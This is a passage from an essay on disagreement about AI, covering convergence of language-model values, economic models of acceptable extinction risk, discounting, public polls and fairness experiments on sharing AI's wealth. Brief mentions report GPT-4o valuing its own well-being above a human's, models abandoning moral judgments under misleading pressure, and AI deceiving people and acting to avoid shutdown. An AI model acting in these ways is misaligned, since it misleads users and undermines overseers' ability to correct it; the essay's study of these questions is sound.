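Two weak models that each pick up the majority answer 70% of the time will agree with each other in 58% of cases. Two strong models that pick it up 95% of the time will agree in over 90%. Agreement rises with capability because stronger models are better at learning what their training text contains, and it would rise just as much if the majority answer were wrong. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data drives the convergence they found, though they did not test this.

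Some of the models' values are unlikely to have come from insight. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few people would think that better reasoning leads to these values. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new values carried over to situations outside the training. So a model's values depend at least partly on its developers' choices.

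Developers' choices may also explain why the models still differ. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Models from the same company tended to cluster together. Within almost every company, the more capable models were further from the American average, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. Someone who shares those priorities might see this as moral progress. Kirgis thinks the differences between companies are consistent with how each one fine-tunes its models, but he could not establish the cause.

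By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement with human preferences in moral dilemmas rises slowly with model size and varies less among larger models. Whether capable models look more or less human therefore depends on the questions and on which people they are compared with. Neither study shows that the models reason better about values.

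A more direct test is whether capable models keep their moral judgments under misleading pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models this way. On factual questions, the more capable models gave way less often (a correlation of −0.78), but on moral questions there was almost no correlation (0.03). The models also gave way more often on moral questions than on factual ones, even when at least seven of the nine had originally given the same answer. If greater capability brought moral understanding, one would expect more capable models to hold their moral judgments somewhat more firmly. But the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only about as often as chance, so it is hard to say how much moral understanding they had in the first place.

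Models can also reach agreement by debating each other. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated who was to blame in a dispute. When they reached the same verdict, they also appealed to more similar values, sharing about three out of five. They may have persuaded each other with good reasons, or both may have given way under pressure and settled on the same words.

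These results matter for one safeguard that Bentham's Bulldog proposes, in which governments would hand over power only if the leading models from rival companies all agreed on a plan. This would help stop one company from building its own interests into the decision, but it would do much less to catch a moral error that all the models had learned from the same books and websites. A better check would be to train models separately on the writings of different moral traditions, let each reflect at length, and see whether they moved towards the same values.

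## How much risk is acceptable

Two people who agree on how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone, and on how rich it will make them if it doesn't, may still disagree about whether to take the gamble. This is because they differ in risk aversion, which is how strongly a person prefers a safe outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff.

### A gamble with agreed odds

The Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In a simplified version of his model, AI kills everyone with probability p and otherwise multiplies everyone's consumption by G. Death counts as 0 and life at today's consumption counts as 6. Jones gets the 6 from the usual American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

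If u(G) is the value of life after a success, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p) × u(G) is more than 6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p = 1 − 6/u(G).

The value of u(G) depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), where c is consumption compared with today's and γ is the person's relative risk aversion. Today c is 1, so an extra unit is worth 1 to everybody. Once consumption has doubled, it is worth a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. Starting from 6 and adding up the worth of each extra unit between 1 and G gives

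- u(G) = 6 + ln G if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility),
- u(G) = 7 − 1/G if γ is 2,
- u(G) = 6.5 − 1/(2G²) if γ is 3.

For a tenfold rise in consumption, the three values are 8.30, 6.90 and 6.495. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinity | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

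The most cautious of these people would accept hardly any more risk for a thousandfold gain than for a tenfold one, because even infinite wealth would add only half a unit of utility to a life already worth 6. For the person with logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds as much utility as the last. The gap between the risks they would accept therefore widens as AI becomes more capable, from about 5 percentage points when AI doubles consumption to 20 when it multiplies consumption by ten and 46 when it multiplies it by a thousand.

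A person's aversion to risk may depend partly on how much better she expects the future to be. Nobody knows what it is like to live in a society a thousand times richer than ours, so someone who expects it to add little to life could be mistaken. AI might give her a more accurate picture. But two people with the same accurate picture could still disagree about what chance of death is worth accepting to get there.

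People who share both forecasts and values can still disagree because their circumstances differ. Suppose two people have a γ of 2, but one consumes half the average and the other twice the average. For a tenfold rise in consumption, the poorer one should accept a risk of up to 26.5%, and the richer one only up to 6.5%. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

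The calculation leaves out growth without AI, longer lifespans, the option of waiting, and future generations. It also assumes that everyone's consumption rises by the same multiple and that no outcome is worse than death.

### Jones's results

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society decides when to switch it off. As people get richer, further growth matters less to them compared with staying alive, and a higher γ means this happens faster. With logarithmic utility (a γ of 1), they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With a γ of 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, at a 2% risk.

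If the yearly risk is 2% instead, none of them should start running the AI. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 2% risk means an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption for each year the AI runs, while the gain is only 10%. A forecast of high enough risk can therefore end this dispute without changing anyone's values.

His fuller model has a single risk at launch, and compares AI with an economy that grows by 2% a year without it. These are the highest risks Jones finds acceptable:

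| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies even less risk than in the simplified version, because ordinary growth would have made them much richer anyway. Longer life justifies far more, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and in this model extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. With 10% growth alone, the boldest person accepts about 18 times as much risk as the most cautious, but if AI also halves the death rate, the ratio falls to about two. People who differ in risk aversion would therefore disagree less about an AI that mainly cured diseases than about one that mainly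 made them rich.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom also weighs years of life, which leads him to conclude that a risk of up to 97% could be worth taking. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway, most of them within decades.

The 97% figure comes from valuing every year of a 1,400-year life equally. Bostrom acknowledges that most people don't value life this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He allows for this with a mild risk aversion of 0.26, typical of health economics, which on its own would lower the limit only to about 93%. Discounting lowers the limit much more, to about 44% if each year counts 3% less than the one before.

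Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about 70 and further centuries would add little. He suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence about the value of a person's thousandth year.

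Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch, since safety research might lower the risk during a delay. Suppose the risk is now 20% and the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Waiting a year then improves her chance of a very long life only if the risk falls below about 18%. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing for months or a few years, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

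Under the same rule, people of different ages have conflicting interests. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year should wait a year only if doing so cuts the risk from 20% to about 11% or less, while a healthy 20-year-old should wait for almost any reduction. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have an interest in an earlier launch, though he notes that an old woman may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. He also warns that nobody fully controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects.

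### Future generations and discounting

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might otherwise live later from existing. To include them, suppose that future people's lives are worth W in total if humanity survives, and that they would eventually get AI's benefits whether or not we launch it now. The highest acceptable risk becomes

p = (u(G) − 6) / (u(G) + W).

People who agree about the odds, the gains and the value of money can still accept very different risks, depending on how much weight they give future people. With logarithmic utility and a tenfold gain, the highest acceptable risk is 27.7% for someone who gives future people no weight, 16.1% for someone who thinks they matter as much in total as everyone now alive (W = 6), and 0.4% for someone who thinks they matter a hundred times as much.

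Jones finds something similar when AI brings only wealth. As the discount on the future approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, even if AI would make consumption infinite. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less can raise the acceptable risk to about 91%, because longer lives mean more people alive in every later period. This result assumes that the choice is between AI now and AI never. If a safer AI could bring the same medicine later, refusing AI today would only delay that medicine. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

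*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also finds that the discount rate matters a lot. A planner who discounts the future only slightly would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

Experts on discounting still disagree about how much future well-being should count. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists who had published on the subject in leading journals, and 185 gave figures. They were asked about pure time preference, the rate at which well-being should count for less each year into the future simply because it comes later. Answers ranged from 0% to 8%, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%. The most common answer was zero, and 38% of the experts chose zero or a rate very near it. Well-being a century from now counts for 61% as much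 as well-being today at a rate of 0.5%, and 0.03% as much at a rate of 8%.

The experts also gave values from 0 to 5 for γ, though most were probably thinking more about inequality between generations than about risk. Some of the disagreement was over method. On average, they wanted the discount rate to be based 62% on ethical considerations and 38% on expected market returns, so a few of the higher values may describe how people behave rather than how they should.

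Despite this, more than three-quarters of the economists could accept an overall discount rate of 2% for public projects, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) reports strong support for 2% among philosophers who work on discounting too, although only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. An earlier version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2022), found that the philosophers were more inclined than the economists to want something other than a utilitarian calculation.

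People with different values can settle on one discount rate for building a dam or cutting emissions. That compromise is less useful for decisions about extinction risk, because extinction would affect all later centuries. A benefit 200 years away counts more than 50 times as much at a 1% annual rate as at 3%, so people who differ by only two percentage points would value the distant future very differently.

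### Risks imposed on others

Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who risks his own life, a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström, who is 58, writes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström lives to 65.

A calculation of expected years of life leaves out consent. Killing 97 people out of 100 so that the other three could live 1,400 years each would produce 4,200 years of life, compared with 4,000 if all 100 lived another 40 years. Many people who might choose a risky operation for themselves would still call this murder.

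Consent matters in less extreme cases too. Imagine a society made up of the three people in the first table, deciding on a tenfold gain. The highest risk it may take depends on its rule for deciding:

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 7.6% |
| A majority must agree | 13.0% |
| Add up everyone's expected value | 17.0% |
| The boldest person decides | 27.7% |

At a risk of 10%, a majority would launch despite one person's objection. At 15%, a planner who added up expected values would launch despite two people's objections. All three people could know the risk and understand each other's values perfectly, and still disagree about which rule is fair. Payment can't always secure consent either, because above a risk of 7.7%, no amount of consumption would make the gamble worthwhile for the most cautious person.

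At present, the companies largely decide how much risk to accept. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) raises the possibility that entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. If they aren't, the last row of the table may be the closest to reality.

### Polls about risk and wrongness

No major poll has asked people for the highest risk they would accept, but two from autumn 2025 asked related questions. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 US adults, who read descriptions of superhuman AI and its possible benefits and risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 64% thought it should never be developed, or only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable, including the 30% of all respondents who said never. Another 16% were content with normal or rapid development, and only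 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

Two-thirds of respondents called abundance a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and two-thirds called possible extinction a good reason not to, so at least 32% must have thought both. But the survey didn't mention a level of risk, so someone who would accept a 5% chance of disaster and someone who would accept none could both ask for AI to be confirmed safe first.

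The opponents were older than average and the supporters younger, the opposite of what one would expect from Bostrom's account of their interests. Older people may think the risk is higher, may care about their grandchildren, or may not want to live for centuries.

Among people who scored well on a quiz about AI's abilities, 72% opposed development under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already saw AI as dangerous were likely to score higher. The gap therefore may not mean that knowledge makes people cautious.

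The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey asked directly about right and wrong. In Eom, Mackey and colleagues' *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (2026), respondents answered as follows:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to create AI, regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
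| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |

If the people who agreed with the first statement meant it literally, they would refuse any gain, however large. That is a value judgment that no forecast of benefits could change. But respondents had just read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars and film recommendations, so their answers may be weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. Few felt strongly either way, with 7% strongly agreeing that creating AI is wrong and 5% strongly agreeing that not creating it would be irresponsible. When Eom and colleagues asked what public debate about AI policy should focus on, respondents on average gave 57% of the focus to science and 42% to the public's values.

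### If AI makes itself safe

Disagreement about acceptable risk may not matter for long, because AI could help researchers make AI safe. The three people in the first table disagree about a tenfold gain only when the risk is between 7.6% and 27.7%. If the risk fell to 1%, all three would accept it without changing their values. Safety research would settle the disagreement if it lowered the risk below the limit of the most cautious person whose consent counts, if people could tell that it had, and if this happened before anyone launched the AI.

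How far the risk could fall is uncertain. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, supposes a 1% risk over the next decade and that spending could remove at most half of it. People who care only about themselves should then spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. If they also give future generations as much total weight as the present one, they should spend 29.5%, which would leave 0.56%. Either level of risk would satisfy the three people above, but not someone who thinks future people matter a hundred times as much in total and whose limit is 0.4%. Jones's assumptions are rough, and in a third of his simulations the best amount to spend was zero. Still, he believes the right amount is far more than anyone spends now (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). People who give different weight to the future would probably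 go on to argue about how much to spend on safety.

It may also be hard to tell when the risk is low enough. Bostrom models safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails, and finds them worth having. But he assumes that such tests can identify a terrible system more easily than they can distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A person with a γ of 2 needs to make that distinction, because their limit is about 13%.

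Competition creates another problem. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than are rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk. Suppose that launching a system carries a 40% risk, so nobody launches it. If a new technique cuts the risk to 20%, the boldest of the three people, whose limit is 27.7%, will go ahead, and everyone will face a 20% risk instead of none.

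Lowering the risk is least likely to persuade people who object to superhuman AI for other reasons. Some of the 30% who never want it may doubt that anyone could prove it safe, and good enough proof could change their minds. Others may not want humans to stop being the most capable beings on Earth, and they would oppose even a perfectly safe superintelligence.

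## Inequality when everyone is richer

Even if everyone trusted a superintelligence to be safe, people would still have to decide who gets what it produces. Many hope that this question will become less urgent. One family's larger share leaves another hungry when food is short, but they argue that with plenty of everything, everyone can have enough, an extra dollar means little to anybody, and shares are not worth fighting over. Engels and Keynes both expected something like this, and advanced AI might produce that abundance.

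How far the stakes would fall depends on γ, the previous section's measure of how fast extra consumption loses its worth. Suppose one person gets 80% of an economy's output and another gets 20%, and the poorer one demands half. If γ is 2 and output is 10, moving from 2 units to 5 is worth 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3 to her. If output is 1,000, she would move from 200 units to 500, which is worth only 0.003. The richer person's potential loss also shrinks to a hundredth of its previous size. If γ is 1, however, she gains ln(5/2), or about 0.92, whatever the output, so a hundredfold rise in output would leave her with as much reason to demand half as before.

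The argument also requires that the new wealth reach people and that they want consumption only for its own sake. But they may also care whether the wealth is divided fairly, or whether they have more than their neighbours.

### What economists expect by 2050

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how AI would change the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

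Respondents made forecasts for three scenarios that describe what AI can do by 2030, but not how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

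These are the economists' median forecasts for 2050, first on their overall view of what will happen and then assuming rapid progress:

| Measure | Recent figure | 2050, overall view | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
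| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

On these forecasts, the typical household would be richer with rapid progress than in the slow scenario, where its income would be about $92,000. But it would also fall further behind the richest. By 2050 the economy would be about 25% larger with rapid progress than on the economists' overall view, while median income would be only 7% higher. The richest tenth of households now own about 22 times as much per household as everyone else. If their share of all wealth reached 80%, they would own 36 times as much.

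The other groups also expected inequality to rise, though superforecasters put the richest tenth's share at only 75% even with rapid progress. The AI experts (the industry and policy groups combined) expected growth of 5.3% a year, faster than the economists did, but a lower median income of $95,000.

None of this amounts to the plenty that the argument from abundance assumes. At 3.5% growth a year, a hundredfold rise in output would take about 134 years. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures they were shown. In February 2026, participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than before, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

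### Pace or effects

Economists could disagree about the future because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about speed. To test this, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions for each outcome and divided the total variance into four parts:

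| Outcome in 2050 | Own uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour-force participation | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Median household income | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The differences between economists are nearly all about effects. They disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace old ones, and how governments will respond.

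The method probably exaggerates this contrast. Economists gave ranges only for their overall view and for the rapid scenario, so the analysis had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists who disagree about which of those two to expect would therefore appear to disagree about AI's effects. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist may picture much more capable AI than another. Still, the gap is wide enough that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes information will settle the matter, because evidence about AI's effects on wages and wealth will build up every year.

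### Three judgments of one forecast

Even if everyone accepted the economists' forecast, they could still disagree about whether rapid progress is better than slow progress, because they could have different views about what makes a distribution good.

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to have much less than others. They would see something wrong with a society in which the richest tenth own 36 times as much as everyone else, even if the median household gains $8,000 a year. Most egalitarians also want people to be better off, so they might accept that society overall. But if equality has value in itself, burning the fortunes of the rich would improve the world in one respect, even if nobody gained. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

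People convinced by the objection often adopt a view Parfit described, that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. On this view, the gap between rich and poor does not matter in itself. In one simple version, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it counts five times as much for a household on $20,000 as for one on $100,000. A loss of about $1,600 a year for a household on $20,000 would then cancel out the median household's gain of about $8,100. The economists' forecasts of median income do not show whether the poorest households would gain or lose, but the forecasts give reason to worry about them because they imply that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid.

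The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether everyone has enough. On this view, the rise from $92,000 to $100,000 matters little if $92,000 is already enough, and the growing fortune of the richest tenth matters little too. The important number is how many households have less than enough, and people would have to agree on how much is enough.

Better forecasts could supply the missing figures for the poorest, but abundance would affect the three views differently. Once every household was well above the line, someone who holds Frankfurt's view would have no complaint. Those who give priority to the worst off would still want to help them, though less and less would be at stake. An egalitarian might have a stronger complaint than today. So anyone who claims that abundance ends conflict over shares is already taking a side in a dispute about values.

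### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt certain policies. These are the shares who said yes to four of them:

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
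| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Economists and the public disagreed most about the job guarantee. Economists expected it to raise labour-force participation more than any other policy, by one or two percentage points by 2030, but to have no effect on growth. They mostly supported unemployment insurance while expecting it to affect neither participation nor growth, so they evidently had other considerations in mind when judging both policies.

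The gap between economists and the public may not reflect different values, because the survey did not give people a shared scenario and each respondent could have been picturing a different future. Differences in expected pace can't explain much of the gap, though. The public gave rapid progress an average probability of 18.1%, about four points more than economists did. Even if a person's chance of supporting guaranteed jobs rose one-for-one with that probability, this difference would account for only about 4 points of the 43-point gap.

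Different beliefs about the policy itself could explain more of the disagreement. Economists may expect the government to create useless jobs or draw workers away from better ones, while the public may expect neither. Or the public may value having a job for its own sake.

### Dividing six dollars

Experiments can go further than surveys because researchers can give everyone the same facts. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) paired online workers who had completed a small task and provisionally assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. Nationally representative samples of a thousand Americans and a thousand Norwegians then took part, and each person decided how to divide one pair's money, with nothing to gain or lose themselves.

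Some of these spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner. Others learned that the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. A third group had a lottery winner too, but redistribution was wasteful, with the winner losing two dollars for every dollar the other worker received. The shares who chose an equal split were:

| Reason for the inequality | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
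| Lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Higher productivity | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Lottery, with wasteful redistribution | 58.1% | 76.0% |

The researchers used these choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are. Egalitarians, who split the money equally even when one worker has produced more, make up 15% of Americans and 36% of Norwegians. Meritocrats, who accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck, are the largest group in both countries, at 38% of Americans and 43% of Norwegians. Libertarians, who let the winner keep everything in either case, make up 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians.

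National differences were larger than political ones. On a scale where 0 means an equal split and 1 means that one worker gets everything, Norwegian conservatives left inequality at 0.32, and non-conservative Americans left it at 0.40.

The lottery case comes close to a pure disagreement about values. Every spectator knew why one worker had more and what it would cost to change that, and no worker's survival depended on the money. Americans still disagreed with each other about what to do. The productivity case is less pure because spectators did not learn how much more the winner had produced, so some may have imagined a much larger difference than others did. People might also choose differently with trillions of dollars at stake instead of six. But the experiment shows that people can disagree about fair shares even when no one is mistaken about the facts or left poor by the outcome.

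The same researchers and a colleague have since run a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that countries differ mostly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a September 2026 press release. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* proposes that Chinese participants may instead have left the division unchanged because they are more reluctant to make an active choice when real money is involved.

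Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.62 between that share and the logarithm of national income per person. If wealth makes people meritocratic, abundance might spread one view of fairness around the world. But the correlation could also arise because meritocratic institutions made those countries rich, or because people come to approve of whatever institutions they live under.

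The people who manage the new wealth may not share the average citizen's view either. Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026) found in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* that American MBA students divided earnings more unequally than the average American did.

### Merit when work earns little

The largest group in both countries judged inequality by who had produced more. Advanced AI could make that test very hard to apply. Almås and colleagues express the three views as formulas for a person's fair share of a total, X. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts that two people produce, and p₁ and p₂ the prices of their work, which neither controls. The first person's fair share is then

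- X/2 for an egalitarian,
- X × a₁/(a₁ + a₂) for a meritocrat,
- X × a₁p₁/(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂) for a libertarian.

Suppose Ann produces three units and Ben produces one, and AI has raised the price of Ann's kind of work to $9 a unit while Ben's sells for $1. The total is $28. An egalitarian would split it equally and give Ann $14, a meritocrat would divide it in proportion to units produced and give her $21, and a libertarian would give her the $27 her work sold for. Now suppose AI does all the work and its output sells for the same total. Ann and Ben each produce nothing, so the meritocrat's formula divides zero by zero. Egalitarians can still split the money equally, and libertarians can still give it to whoever owns the machines, but meritocrats can't divide it until they decide what else counts as merit.

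People would probably disagree about whether the rich deserve their wealth. An investor might say that she earned her fortune by backing an AI company early, while her neighbour calls it luck. Inherited shares are harder to defend on grounds of merit. *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice* (Lu, 2024), an experiment with American and Chinese spectators, found that Americans strongly disliked inequality that came from parents' transfers of wealth. *They Never Had a Chance* (Dong, Huang and Lien, 2022) found that judgments of merit also depend on why one person outperformed another. A worker whose employer pays for the best AI system may look less deserving than one who gets the same results through practice.

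Some people are already willing to pay to punish those who let AI do their work. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had people in the United Kingdom count emojis in five pictures for a bonus of £1, and some of them could ask a language model for the answer. Another 491 people then received 40 pence each and could spend it to destroy those bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence and gained the spender nothing. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the model for every picture, and they destroyed less when a person had used it less.

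Part of that 36% may be spite, since people in similar games sometimes destroy money for no apparent reason. Counting emojis is also useless except as a test of effort, whereas a customer who wants a working program may not care who wrote it. Still, the study suggests that the link between effort and reward matters to people even when the result is just as good. People may also struggle to tell who has made an effort. Participants destroyed more of the bonuses of people who said they had not used the model than of people whose records showed they had not.

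People's views of fairness may change as work disappears. Almås and colleagues describe a study in which people who had been unemployed became less willing to accept that others were entitled to their earnings. In another, people who had lost a tournament later gave more to other losers. Mass unemployment might therefore make a country more egalitarian, perhaps enough to end some disputes. But it would have influenced people's views without giving them good reasons to agree, unless losing a job teaches people something true about luck.

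### What facts do to opinions on redistribution

Meritocrats who agree about fairness can still disagree about taxes because they have different beliefs about how the rich got rich. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) found in *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* that people who think the rich got rich through selfishness are more likely to see inequality as unfair and to support redistribution. In many countries, people are sharply divided over whether selfishness is how the rich got rich. Better information should help with disagreements like this.

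So far, giving people information about inequality has generally had little effect on their support for redistribution. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva showed randomly chosen Americans figures on inequality and taxes, partly tailored to each person's income. Those who saw the figures became much more concerned about inequality but hardly changed their minds about taxes and benefits, except that support for the estate tax roughly doubled once people learned how few estates pay it. A meta-analysis published by the OECD in 2021 found the same pattern across dozens of experiments, with sizeable effects on concern about inequality and small ones on support for redistribution.

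Low trust in government explains some of this. Someone may learn that inequality is worse than she thought and still oppose giving more money to a government she expects to waste it. The estate tax result fits this explanation, because those respondents learned something about the policy itself. Most of the other figures were about a problem, and respondents had to work out for themselves whether a tax would solve it. An AI system that could answer questions about how a particular tax works might therefore do more to change people's views than a page of statistics about inequality.

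As Stevenson held, people's attitudes also decide which facts matter to them. A meritocrat who learns that a fortune came from luck has a reason to tax it, but a libertarian does not. In Sweden, Mounir Karadja, Johanna Mollerstrom and David Seim (2017) found that most people thought they ranked lower in the income distribution than they did. Learning the truth made people want less redistribution, but only if they already leaned to the right. Accurate information can therefore change only one side's views, which may widen the gap.

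### A hundred plots on the shore

Some goods stay scarce no matter how rich everyone becomes. The value of a positional good depends on having more or better of it than other people. Suppose a shore has 100 building plots, 1,000 families want one, and each would pay up to five years' income. The 100 richest families get the plots, at a price close to the most the 101st-richest family would pay. If that family earns $200,000 a year, a plot costs about $1 million.

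AI now raises every income a hundredfold. The next family earns $20 million and would pay $100 million for a plot, so that becomes the price. All the families can buy much more of everything that AI can make, but the same 100 can afford a plot and the other 900 still cannot.

If incomes rise unequally, a family can become much richer and still be unable to buy something it could afford before. Suppose most incomes rise a hundredfold, but a family that earned $150,000 owned shares in an AI company and now earns a thousand times as much, or $150 million. It can outbid a family whose income rose from $250,000 to $25 million, so the second family can no longer afford a home by the sea. The second family's complaint about inequality does not depend on envy, since it has lost something it could once have bought.

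Technology could still help, through artificial islands or a simulation good enough for people who only want to look at the sea. Families could also take turns, or a town could make the whole shore a public park. None of this would satisfy someone who wants a seaside plot because few others have one, since each new island would make owning a plot less special. Likewise, if ten people each want to be the richest of the ten, nine will be disappointed however rich they all become. Societies can soften this by having many kinds of rank, so that one person is the best chess player in town and another has the finest garden.

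It is uncertain how much of human desire is positional. Economists expect that rapid AI progress would leave Americans slightly less satisfied with their lives, despite higher incomes. This is consistent with relative position mattering a lot, but lost jobs or loneliness could have the same effect.

### Whether the very rich would give it away

Inequality might matter less if the rich gave most of their money away. Forethought sets out an argument that they would. People soon run out of things they want for themselves, but there are always more people to help. On this argument, people would spend a larger share of each extra dollar on others as they got richer, even if they cared about others only a little.

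A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Let a woman's satisfaction each year be

10 × ln(c) + g,

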